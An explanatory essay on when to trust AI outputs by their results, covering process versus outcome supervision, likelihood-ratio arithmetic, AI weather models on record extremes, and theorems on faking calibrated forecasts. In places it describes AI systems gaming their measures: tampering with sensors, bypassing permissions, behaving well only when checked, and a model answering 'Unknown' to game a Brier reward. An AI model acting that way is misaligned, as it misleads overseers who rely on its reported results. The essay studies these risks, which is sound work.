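# Judging AI outputs by their results when the reasoning cannot be followed

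## What it means to accept an answer by its results

Suppose a company asks an AI system which of two products to launch, and the system recommends the one every manager would have dropped. It gives a long explanation, but nobody at the company can tell whether the explanation is any good. The managers can ignore the advice, or they can launch the product and look at the sales. If they launch it, are happy with the sales, and use the system again for their next decision, they have accepted its answer by its results.

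Outcome-based acceptance here means relying on an output because of what happened after someone used it, not because anyone checked the reasoning. In process-based evaluation, people judge an output by the steps or reasons that led to it, before any results are known, as when an engineer approves a bridge from the calculations.

Some fields already accept work that no one understands. Researchers at Princeton University and IIT Madras used deep learning to design circuits by starting from the properties they wanted. ZME Science quotes the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, as saying of the designs, "Humans cannot understand them, but they can work better." Engineers can test such a chip and learn most of what a buyer wants to know. In mathematics, a program can instead check each inference in a formal proof, so people can know that a proof holds before anyone understands why. In September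 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The proof is correct, but mathematicians have learned little from it, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems*. No such program exists for a product launch or a change of policy, so people who cannot follow the reasons for one have to wait for the results.

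An AI system's output is what it produces, such as a recommendation or a piece of code, and the outcome is what happens in the world once someone acts on it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that nearly all current AI assurance assesses outputs, although the outcome also depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and under what oversight. A high benchmark score measures a system's outputs, so it doesn't show what the outcome will be when people act on them.

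### Supervising the steps or the results

The contrast between process and outcome entered discussions of AI safety largely through an April 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They said that almost none of it was new, and credited what was new mainly to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. The post discusses how to train AI systems, a slightly different question from when to believe them, but its arguments apply to both.

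In a process-based system, people understand how the task breaks down into steps and supervise those steps directly. An outcome-based system learns end to end from feedback on final results. An adviser on business decisions, for example, could be built either way. The outcome-based design trains a neural network on trades, launches and hires according to their returns, so the network learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight. The process-based design trains it to imitate actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each proposal. The two approaches can also be combined, with people shortlisting actions that seem about equally good and a black-box predictor of long-term returns choosing among them.

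Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for judging AI systems by their process rather than their outcomes. First, many important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead and much of government policy, produce outcomes too late to learn from, or none at all. Archaeologists never see an outcome that confirms the date of the earliest stone tools, but they trust the date because they can follow the argument from the magnetic record in the sediment. Second, a capable system can game the measure of success. Nobody knows how to specify "no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them" as a target, so designers use stand-ins, and a strong enough optimiser will raise the stand-in by whatever route is easiest, including tampering with the sensor that measures it.

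In a comment on the post, Ivan Vendrov doubted that process-based systems stay easy to reason about as they grow. Vendrov expected to be better at predicting the behaviour and failures of a system tuned to a particular outcome in a particular environment than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Both can fail catastrophically on inputs chosen to break them, but such inputs are probably easier to generate automatically for the learned system, and so easier to guard against. People might then do more good with their limited attention by specifying the outcome than by inspecting the steps.

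This seems right where its premise holds. Knowing what a system was tuned for tells people a lot about what it will do, provided that the target is what they want and the environment stays roughly the same. A thirty-year forecast doesn't meet these conditions, because there is no outcome to tune against.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared language models trained on grade-school word problems with feedback on either the final answer alone or the reasoning steps. The two approaches led to similar rates of wrong final answers, 23.5% for a model trained on final answers and 22.3% for one trained to imitate human solutions. Human annotators then looked for mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer. They found at least one wrong step in 12.4% of these solutions from a model trained on final answers,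 compared with 3.8% from a model trained on feedback about each step. These figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both annotators marked gives 2.1% and 0.5%, while counting those that either one marked gives 22.8% and 7.1%.

On the central estimate, about one in eight right answers would have come from bad reasoning. How much that matters depends on the use. A shopper who only wants a total can use the number anyway, but a pupil who copies the working learns a mistake. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback suits tasks with a "reliable and complete" measure of success and that process feedback suits the rest. They also warned that outcome feedback probably looks better in mathematics than it would elsewhere, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer, whereas in other work bad behaviour such as manipulating a user can raise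 the score. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that AI agents, which act through a series of software tools, may bypass a permission on the way to a correct result, so good results alone do not rule out luck.

Inspecting the steps has its own weaknesses. The reasoning that a language model writes out need not be the computation that produced its answer. And anyone who accepts only steps they can understand will reject some good answers. When AlphaGo played the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move was good because the reward in Go, which is for winning, is perfectly specified. Where the measure may be faulty, a baffling strategy with a high score might be a discovery that humans had missed, or a bad strategy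 in an unfamiliar situation where the measure no longer works. The paper sees no general way for people to tell which. Its training method rewards an agent for how useful an overseer predicts each step will be, not for the step's later results. The paper accepts that such an agent will miss some excellent strategies.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, uses "process" more broadly. Output-focused evaluation examines the product, and process-focused evaluation examines whatever produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it and try to follow its claims (output-focused), or look into its peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it (process-focused). For an AI system, the process includes its training and, as far as anyone can discover them, its aims.

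Most real judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a police investigator finds Bob's alibi detailed and consistent, and believes it partly because Bob could hardly invent such a consistent false story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

Accepting the textbook by its results would mean building something that relies on it and seeing whether it works. Reading the textbook and checking up on the professors are other ways of evaluating it. But results also feed into process-focused evaluation, which Carlsmith treats as a problem of generalisation. People see how a system behaves on tasks they can check and infer how it will behave on tasks they cannot. They might train it on the easiest grade of physics problems and test it on the next grade up to learn something about a grade too hard for them to mark. A track record works in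 much the same way, as evidence about the system that people apply to its next answer. The inference fails if the system behaves well only where it expects to be checked.

### How much a result is worth

The strength of this evidence has an exact measure. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a given result if the advice is sound, divided by the probability of seeing it if the advice is unsound. Bayes' rule turns it into a change of belief:

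odds after the result = likelihood ratio × odds before the result

Suppose sound advice succeeds 70% of the time and unsound advice 50%, because bad decisions often turn out well by luck. Suppose also that the advice is equally likely to be sound or unsound at the start, so the odds that it is sound are 1 to 1. A single success has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, which raises the odds to 1.4 to 1, a probability of 1.4/2.4, or about 58%. A single failure instead has a ratio of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and lowers the probability to about 38%.

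If the decisions are independent of one another, the ratios multiply. Seven successes and three failures give 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.3, which raises the probability that the advice is sound from 50% to only about 70%. Sound advice succeeds seven times in ten on average, so even a typical record for sound advice leaves roughly a 30% chance that the advice is unsound. The same success rate over 40 decisions gives a ratio of about 27 and a probability of 96%. The result also depends on the starting probability. If a prior look at the system had put it at 10%, one success would raise it to 13%. Process-focused evaluation is therefore useful even when it is inconclusive, because it sets the starting probability.

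People tend to judge a single decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions that stated the relevant probabilities. In one account, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias.

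When all the probabilities are known, the outcome carries no information about the quality of the decision; its likelihood ratio is 1. Baron and Hershey did allow that outcomes can be informative when the judge lacks information that the decision-maker had. They can also be informative over a series of similar decisions, as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck shows what share of them are red. Both conditions hold for an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow, so judging it by its results is not a fallacy. It is usually a fallacy, though, to believe in the system after one spectacular success.

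The arithmetic so far is based on people seeing the outcome itself, but they normally see a report of it, such as a sales figure or a sensor reading. If the report is "success" whatever happened, its probability is 1 whether the advice is sound or unsound. The ratio is then 1, and a thousand such reports leave belief at 50%. If half of all failures are recorded as successes, a reported success has a ratio of 0.85/0.75 and raises belief to 53% instead of 58%. A reported success can even be evidence that the advice is unsound. If sound systems come with accurate reports and unsound ones always come with a report of success, the ratio for a reported success is 0.7/1, which should lower belief to 41%. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing the task, is one way that reports can stop matching outcomes. The same arithmetic applies to Bob's alibi, where a consistent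 story counts in his favour only because liars seldom manage to tell one.

### What the results have to be like

Most technical fields rely on trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes ways this process can fail. A software executive who pays developers for fewer error messages on a dashboard ends up with software that fails silently. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm became apparent only after decades of large-scale use. In an invented case, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that works as advertised, and nobody asks whether it can easily be turned into a bomb. Each would have been judged a success on results that showed almost nothing about these problems.

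Failures like these and the arithmetic suggest five conditions under which people can reasonably act on an answer they do not understand and judge it by its results. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- The outcome is prompt. It arrives before people have to decide whether to rely on the system again, and soon enough for a long series of results to build up.
- The outcome is attributable to the decision. People need some estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had they decided differently, because a product launched in a booming market may sell well whatever the quality of the advice.
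- The observed outcomes are representative. They cover failures too rare to show up in ordinary use, and effects that appear only when a great many people use the system.
- The measurement is independent. The system under judgement has no influence over the instrument, the person or the record that reports how things turned out.
- A bad outcome is reversible. This condition concerns the price of the evidence more than its strength: in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do serious, lasting harm, people can afford to learn from failures, and elsewhere the failure that settles the question may be the one they needed to prevent.

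## AI weather forecasts, checked against the weather every day

Weather forecasting comes closer to meeting these conditions than almost any other use of AI. Forecasters can check each day's forecast against the actual weather at thousands of places. Because a forecast doesn't change the weather, they can compare rival models on the same day without guessing what would have happened if they had used a different one. A model also can't tamper with the thermometer readings used to check it. Forecast accuracy is easy to observe, but it is harder to determine whether a storm warning saved lives, since that depends on how people responded.

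### How a learned model makes a forecast

A traditional forecast comes from a program that solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. A meteorologist who doubts the result can ask which physical processes produced it. A leading program of this kind is the Integrated Forecasting System of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries.

A learned model is a neural network that developers train on an archive of past weather. They give the network the state of the atmosphere at one moment, compare its output with the archived state some hours later, and adjust the network to reduce the difference. Forecasters can then run the trained network repeatedly on its own output to extend the forecast to ten days or more. Most such models still start from an estimate of today's weather that a physical model helped produce. But the network contains no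 hand-written equations of motion, and its forecast comes with no derivation.

The usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which researchers work out separately for each lead time, meaning the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it is for:

RMSE = √( Σ w × (forecast − observed)² / Σ w )

The sums run over places and times. The weight w accounts for the area of each grid cell, because cells on a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles. Squaring makes large errors count for more, so one error of 4 degrees adds as much as sixteen errors of 1 degree. Developers often train the network to minimise this squared error, so the test and the training target are nearly the same.

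By 2026 weather services were using learned models every day. ECMWF put its own, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation in 2025 (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*). According to ECMWF, the system produces forecasts more than ten times faster than the physical model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. A second version followed on 12 May 2026, the same day as an upgrade to the physical model (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF says it wants to combine the two approaches rather than replace the physical model.

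The US weather agency, NOAA, also runs a learned model, an ensemble of learned forecasts (many forecasts for the same period, each slightly different), and a larger ensemble that pools the learned forecasts with physical ones. In early tests, the pooled ensemble outperformed both the learned and the physical ensembles on their own, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's model had given the most accurate hurricane track forecasts of the year up to early September, ahead of the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center.

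### Hotter than anything in the archive

Most of the days behind these scores are fairly ordinary. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the models on weather more extreme than anything in their training data. They took the world's land surface without Antarctica, which comes to 244,450 grid cells a quarter of a degree across. For each cell and each calendar month they found the highest temperature in the archive between 1979 and 2017, the period on which developers had trained almost all of the models:

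record(cell, month) = highest temperature in that cell and month, 1979–2017

A heat record is any reading in the test year above that value. Cold and wind records are defined the same way, using the lowest temperature and the highest wind speed. A January day in Siberia can therefore set a heat record while well below freezing, if it is warmer than every January reading there in 39 years. Zhang and colleagues did not update the threshold when a reading in the test period broke a record, because nobody had retrained the models on the new value.

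The data for 2020 contain 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can account for many of these, because it can break the record in hundreds of neighbouring cells for several days in a row.

The main comparison tested three learned models from 2022 and 2023 against HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physical model. The learned models were Pangu-Weather from Huawei, GraphCast from Google DeepMind and FuXi from Fudan University. Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models had lower wind errors at nearly every lead time.

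The order reversed for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times, when forecasts are normally most dependable, and smaller beyond five days. The result was the same in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones.

The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if each output had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES had roughly the same error on cold records whatever the margin, and it only slightly underestimated large heat and wind records.

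The learned models also forecast too few record-breaking events, and they tended to miss the same ones. If GraphCast and Pangu-Weather agreed, that was weaker evidence for a forecast than it seemed, because both were trained on the same archive.

### Why good average scores did not reveal this

There were about 179 million readings in 2020, two a day in each of 244,450 cells. Roughly one in 1,100 of them, 162,751 in total, was a heat record.

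Suppose a physical model is typically wrong by 2 degrees on ordinary readings and 3 degrees on heat records, while a learned model is wrong by 1.8 and 5 degrees. Their overall errors are 2.00 and 1.81 degrees, so the learned model looks about 10% better. The learned model's typical error on heat records would have to reach 29 degrees for the overall errors to be equal.

More years of the same scores would give a more precise average, but they would not help much in judging how a model handles record-breaking weather. A good average is almost as likely from a model that fails on it as from one that doesn't (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Anyone who cares about record-breaking events has to think of scoring them separately before relying on the model in a heatwave.

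The physical model's equations apply in the same way whether or not the weather breaks a historical record, which gives its users some further evidence that it will make reasonable forecasts of weather nobody has seen before. They have no such evidence for a network fitted to 39 years of weather. Zhang and colleagues think this difference probably explains their results, and they point to FourCastNet, a learned model that forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. GraphCast, however, forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well. A record for one grid cell can still resemble weather elsewhere in the archive, and GraphCast may have done well because storms in other regions had developed in a similar way.

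### Is the record test fair?

Zhang and colleagues chose their cases by the weather that occurred, which can distort a comparison. If critics judge forecasts only on days when a disaster struck, a forecaster who predicts disaster every day will score best. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues discussed it and ran other checks, including one limited to cases where GraphCast and HRES had both forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

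Zhang then joined a follow-up that weakens the original conclusion. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted misses and false alarms in forecasts for 2022, adding a more recent learned model, Microsoft's Aurora. For heat records, with lead times of one to ten days pooled, they found:

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast for each one that happened |
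|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught more of the heat records than any learned model, but about two in three of the records it forecast did not occur. It generally did best when the models were scored only where records occurred. On a measure that also counts false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three learned models at the longer lead times. That measure isn't neutral either, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. A health service preparing for a heatwave might well want misses penalised more heavily than false alarms.

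Older learned models also tend to average over the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow has an even chance of reaching 38 or 42 degrees, and the local record is 41. A network trained on squared error will forecast 40, the average, because that minimizes the expected squared error. It will never forecast a record here, though the chance of one is 50%, and it will be 2 degrees too cool whenever the record is broken. The shortfall grows with more extreme outcomes, even if the average is exactly right. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) conclude that errors which grow with the size of the record do not on their own show that a model has a ceiling.

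This explanation seems right about the growing errors, but it doesn't explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of the physical model, so in the example it would forecast either 38 or 42. On days that reach 42, it would be exactly right half the time and 4 degrees out the other half, an RMSE of 2.8 compared with 2 for the averaged forecast. To do better on record days, a single run must either lean towards extremes in general or contain real information about when they will come. For heat, the 1.52 in the table suggests that leaning towards extremes accounts for a good part of HRES's advantage. The learned models' weakness in wind looks more real, because Biegert and colleagues found that HRES forecast almost exactly as many wind records as occurred, while each learned model missed at least 90% of them.

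### What newer models do on records

Newer learned models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble of forecasts. In the example, about half the forecasts in a good ensemble would be near 38 and half near 42, so forecasters could estimate a 50% chance of a record. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because developers train them on the same archive.

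This expectation now looks wrong for heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble across all of 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physical ensemble on heat records, and GenCast scored 21% better. The learned ensembles' probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that heat records occurred about as often as the forecasts implied.

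Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. When London broke its local temperature record on 19 July 2022, every member of the physical ensemble was too cool even 12 hours beforehand. Physical equations hold beyond the historical record, but that did not guarantee good forecasts of these extremes. The comparison is slightly unfair to the physical ensemble, because weather services usually correct the raw output statistically before they issue a forecast. A simple correction reduced the physical ensemble's share to 9–16%, although the learned ensembles still gave better probabilities.

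Van Velthoven and colleagues went further beyond the records, testing four learned ensembles at thresholds up to two standard deviations above the old maximum, where the standard deviation measures how much a month's hottest reading varies from year to year. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles beat the physical one by 18–34% at the record itself and by 55–62% at the furthest threshold. This doesn't completely reverse the earlier result, because much of the gain came from avoiding false alarms. The physical ensemble forecast these most extreme readings about eight times too often. Only 28 of them occurred in the whole year, and on those the forecasts from WeatherNext 2 were about 18% worse than the physical ones, but 28 readings, some perhaps from the same heatwave, are too few to settle much about the heatwaves that matter most.

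Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. Evacuation plans also depend on wind strength, and FGN underestimated the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

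ECMWF's own AIFS has similar gaps. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of six extreme heat episodes 10 to 15 days ahead. The single-forecast version of AIFS had the lowest temperature error of any model, but the physical model identified a larger share of the extreme readings than any of the six learned models. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS predicts more than 10 mm of rain too rarely. One year of evidence suggests that the gap Zhang and colleagues found has closed for heat records where forecasters use the newer ensembles, but it remains for the strongest winds.

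### The weather that forecasts are checked against

Most grid cells have no thermometer. To estimate the atmosphere in every cell, ECMWF combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast from its physical model, as it explains in *From observations to forecasts* (2026). It makes ERA5, the archive of past decades used to train most learned models, in a similar way. The "observed" temperature used to score a forecast is therefore partly the output of a physical model, and most learned models have been trained to reproduce that kind of output.

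The choice of dataset makes little difference on an ordinary day, but it can decide the result for records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat-record readings for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational estimate of the same weather. Only 317,268 appear in both. Zhang and colleagues found 338,235 wind records for 2020 in the operational data, more than six times as many as in ERA5, possibly because the operational data have finer resolution.

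Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring each model against its own reference, ERA5 for the standard learned models and the operational estimate for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the same three learned models and HRES against one reference at a time, on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three learned models had lower errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the lowest error when it was the operational estimate. The forecasts and chosen events were the same in both comparisons. On wind records, HRES had a lower error than the learned models with either reference, which is further reason to take their weakness there seriously.

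A network's error would be harder to notice if the reference data had the same error. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones, as Chalumeau and colleagues point out, so a network that had learned to make cyclones too weak could still closely match it.

Weather stations offer a more independent check because their readings do not depend on any model. They are not entirely separate evidence, since ECMWF feeds the readings into both of its reference datasets. Wessel and colleagues repeated their comparison at 5,778 stations, and the learned ensembles again forecast heat records better than the physical ensemble, with Brier scores 7–19% better. But 50–52% of the station records were hotter than anything in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical one. These shares are much higher than those from the gridded data, perhaps because a station measures one spot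 and a forecast covers a cell many kilometres wide.

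## The forecaster who knows nothing and passes the test

Weather services can rank their models because several models forecast the same day's weather. Someone with only one forecaster has just its forecasts and the outcomes. Statisticians and economists have studied how much this record can show about whether the forecaster knows anything. In the worst case it shows nothing, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass any test that a real expert can be relied on to pass.

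### Calibration

One day's weather can't show that a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was wrong, so people have to judge a long series of such forecasts together. They often check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defined it by taking all the days on which a forecaster gave a probability close to some value, say 30%, and finding the share of those days on which it rained. The forecaster is well calibrated if that share is close to 30% and the same holds for every other value the forecaster uses.

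Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, express this as a score, where zero is perfect:

calibration score = Σ (n / t) × (r − p)²

The sum runs over each probability p that the forecaster uses. The forecaster gave p on n of the t days, and it rained on a share r of those n days.

Calibration does expose some bad forecasters. Foster and Vohra cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time. Pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time.

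But as Dawid himself noted, where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Suppose that over 100 days a sharper forecaster says 90% on 20 days, of which 18 are rainy, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 are rainy. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and far more useful. The Brier score, the squared-error measure used for the heat records, does distinguish the two. Lower is better, and the sharper forecaster scores 0.12, while the one who always says 30% scores 0.21.

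Calibration can even favour the less useful forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest is more useful but less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, rather than one in ten.

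### How ignorance can pass

A forecaster who says "30%" every day needs to know how often it rains to be calibrated. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can do without this knowledge by choosing forecasts partly at random, using a rule based only on past forecasts and outcomes. This forecaster is almost certain to become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days.

The randomness is essential. An opponent who controls the weather and can predict every forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be off by at least 50 points. But an opponent who has to fix the weather before the forecaster randomly picks a forecast can't make every possible forecast look bad.

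The proof treats forecasting as a game against this opponent:

1. The game lasts a fixed number of days. Each day the forecaster picks one of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and the opponent picks rain or no rain. The forecaster wants a low calibration score and the opponent wants a high one. Both may randomise.
2. Suppose the opponent has to announce a strategy first, including the odds on any dice but not how they will land. The forecaster can then work out the true probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest 10%. No forecast is more than 5 points from the true probability, so over enough days the calibration score will almost certainly be no more than about 0.05², or 0.0025.
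3. By the minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, a player in a finite game of this kind loses nothing by announcing a strategy first, as long as the strategy can be random. So the forecaster has a random strategy that does just as well when the opponent moves second.
4. That strategy works against everything the opponent could do, including every fixed sequence of weather. The forecaster doesn't need to know which sequence is coming.

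A tester could look for patterns that calibration misses. If the weather repeats two dry days and two wet days, saying "50%" every day is calibrated, but a tester who separately scored the days that follow two dry days would find that it always rains on them. But Foster and Vohra describe a later proof that an ignorant forecaster can, in the long run, pass at once all such checks that a computer could carry out.

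Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem extends beyond calibration. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who states the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then an ignorant forecaster has a randomized strategy that also has at least a 95% chance of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes.

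A one-day test can fail a forecaster only for giving a probability of 5% or less to what happened, because otherwise it would fail true experts too often. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass by saying "50%". For longer tests, the proof uses the same game with "pass" and "fail" in place of the calibration score. Any strategy the opponent announces, even a random one, amounts to a set of probabilities for the weather, so the forecaster can state those probabilities and pass as a true expert would. The minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster can do as well without hearing the opponent's strategy first. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a random choice among fair tests is itself a fair test.

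If a forecaster is either a true expert or someone using this strategy, the likelihood ratio for a pass is about 1, so a pass should hardly change anyone's mind about which they are.

### What restores the power of tests

Each known way around these results drops one of the assumptions in the proof. In *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, Dekel and Feinberg (2005) require the forecaster to give a complete theory before any data arrive, with a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. Their test assigns each theory a set of infinite sequences. The set is certain to contain the real sequence if the theory is true, but has no chance of containing it under most other theories. If the theory is a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, the set could be all the sequences in which the share of heads settles at 30%. They proved that for at least one test of this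 kind, any random strategy an ignorant forecaster uses will fail on some sequences.

A version of the test that allows a small chance of rejecting a true theory can reject a theory after finitely many outcomes, but it can never accept one in finite time. Even rejection may take an extremely long time. The proof also assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, though later work avoided this assumption.

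Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, found that any test an ignorant forecaster can't pass has to use what the forecaster would have predicted if earlier outcomes had been different, as well as the daily forecasts. Testers could in principle get those predictions from an AI model by freezing it and running it on invented histories, but they would still have no deadline for a verdict.

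Comparing rival forecasters is more practical. In the 100-day example, the actual weather is about a billion times as probable under the sharper forecaster's probabilities as under a constant 30%. We can see which forecaster did better without knowing the true chance of rain. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), when one of two experts knows the true process, a suitable test identifies that expert unless the two sets of forecasts are close.

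However, the better of two forecasters may still be poor. A Brier score of 0.21 is the best anyone can achieve if each day has an independent 30% chance of rain, but it is a bad score if the weather is easier to predict. If none of the rivals is informed, they can all produce false forecasts that pass a test meant to identify the one who knows the truth. And a forecaster who can see an informed rival's forecasts can copy them.

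*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) instead limits how much computing the forecaster can do. In one of its tests, the wet and dry days spell out a large number in binary, followed by what may be its prime factors. A forecaster who sees the number and then gives the correct factors very little probability fails if those factors appear. A true expert rarely fails, because events an expert considers very unlikely rarely happen. An ignorant forecaster who was sure to pass would have a fast way to factor any number, and Fortnow and Vohra consider such a method unlikely to exist. This shows that faking expertise can be very hard, but real weather doesn't spell out factorisations, and simple random rules are enough to fake calibration.

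The tester can also rule out some theories in advance. Suppose the tester knows that each day's weather is like a toss of the same coin, but doesn't know the coin's bias. The proof requires a lottery between possible theories to be a possible theory itself, but a lottery between a 20% coin and a 60% coin is not a single coin. An ignorant forecaster would have to name one bias, and a long run of days would show whether it was right. However, a true expert fails this test if the weather isn't like a coin after all. Weaker assumptions may not help. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that an ignorant forecaster can still pass with finite data if the tester assumes only that the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their probability.

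### How far the theorems reach

The theorems guarantee that someone who chooses forecasts in order to pass will pass, even on the least favorable data. They do not make it likely that a forecaster with a good record is ignorant. Tetlock's pundits were apparently trying to be right, and they failed badly.

People also seldom need a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra point out that an informed fund manager only has to outperform some alternative. But they add that a manager can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of rare, large losses, so the comparison has to account for those possible losses.

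Training on a score can teach an AI system to avoid answering, even if it doesn't intend to fool anyone. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on about 50,000 forecasting questions with known answers. When the reward was only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of samples. A correct guess made with low confidence earned little, so the reward did little to encourage guessing. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4% and made the model more accurate.

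Training on outcomes can still improve a model's forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested models on 965 questions kept out of training. Every version trained with proper scoring rules, which give honest probabilities the best expected score, had better Brier scores and calibration than the original model. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that honest forecasting is also optimal for an AI agent that updates its forecasts over time, as long as no information about the outcome leaks to it.

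### When the answers leak

That condition is hard to meet. Waiting for new events is slow, so researchers often use backtests, in which they ask a model about past events as if they had not happened yet. The model may have read about the outcome in training, or may find it through a search engine, even one restricted to old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, although the date had no strong link with politics until 2021.

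The choice of questions can give away the answer too. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a model has the information that it is taking a backtest in 2025, it can infer that the answer is no, because the question has already been settled and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

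Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as pulling the forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the true answer. The remaining error is 1 − w of what it was, so the Brier score falls by a share

1 − (1 − w)²

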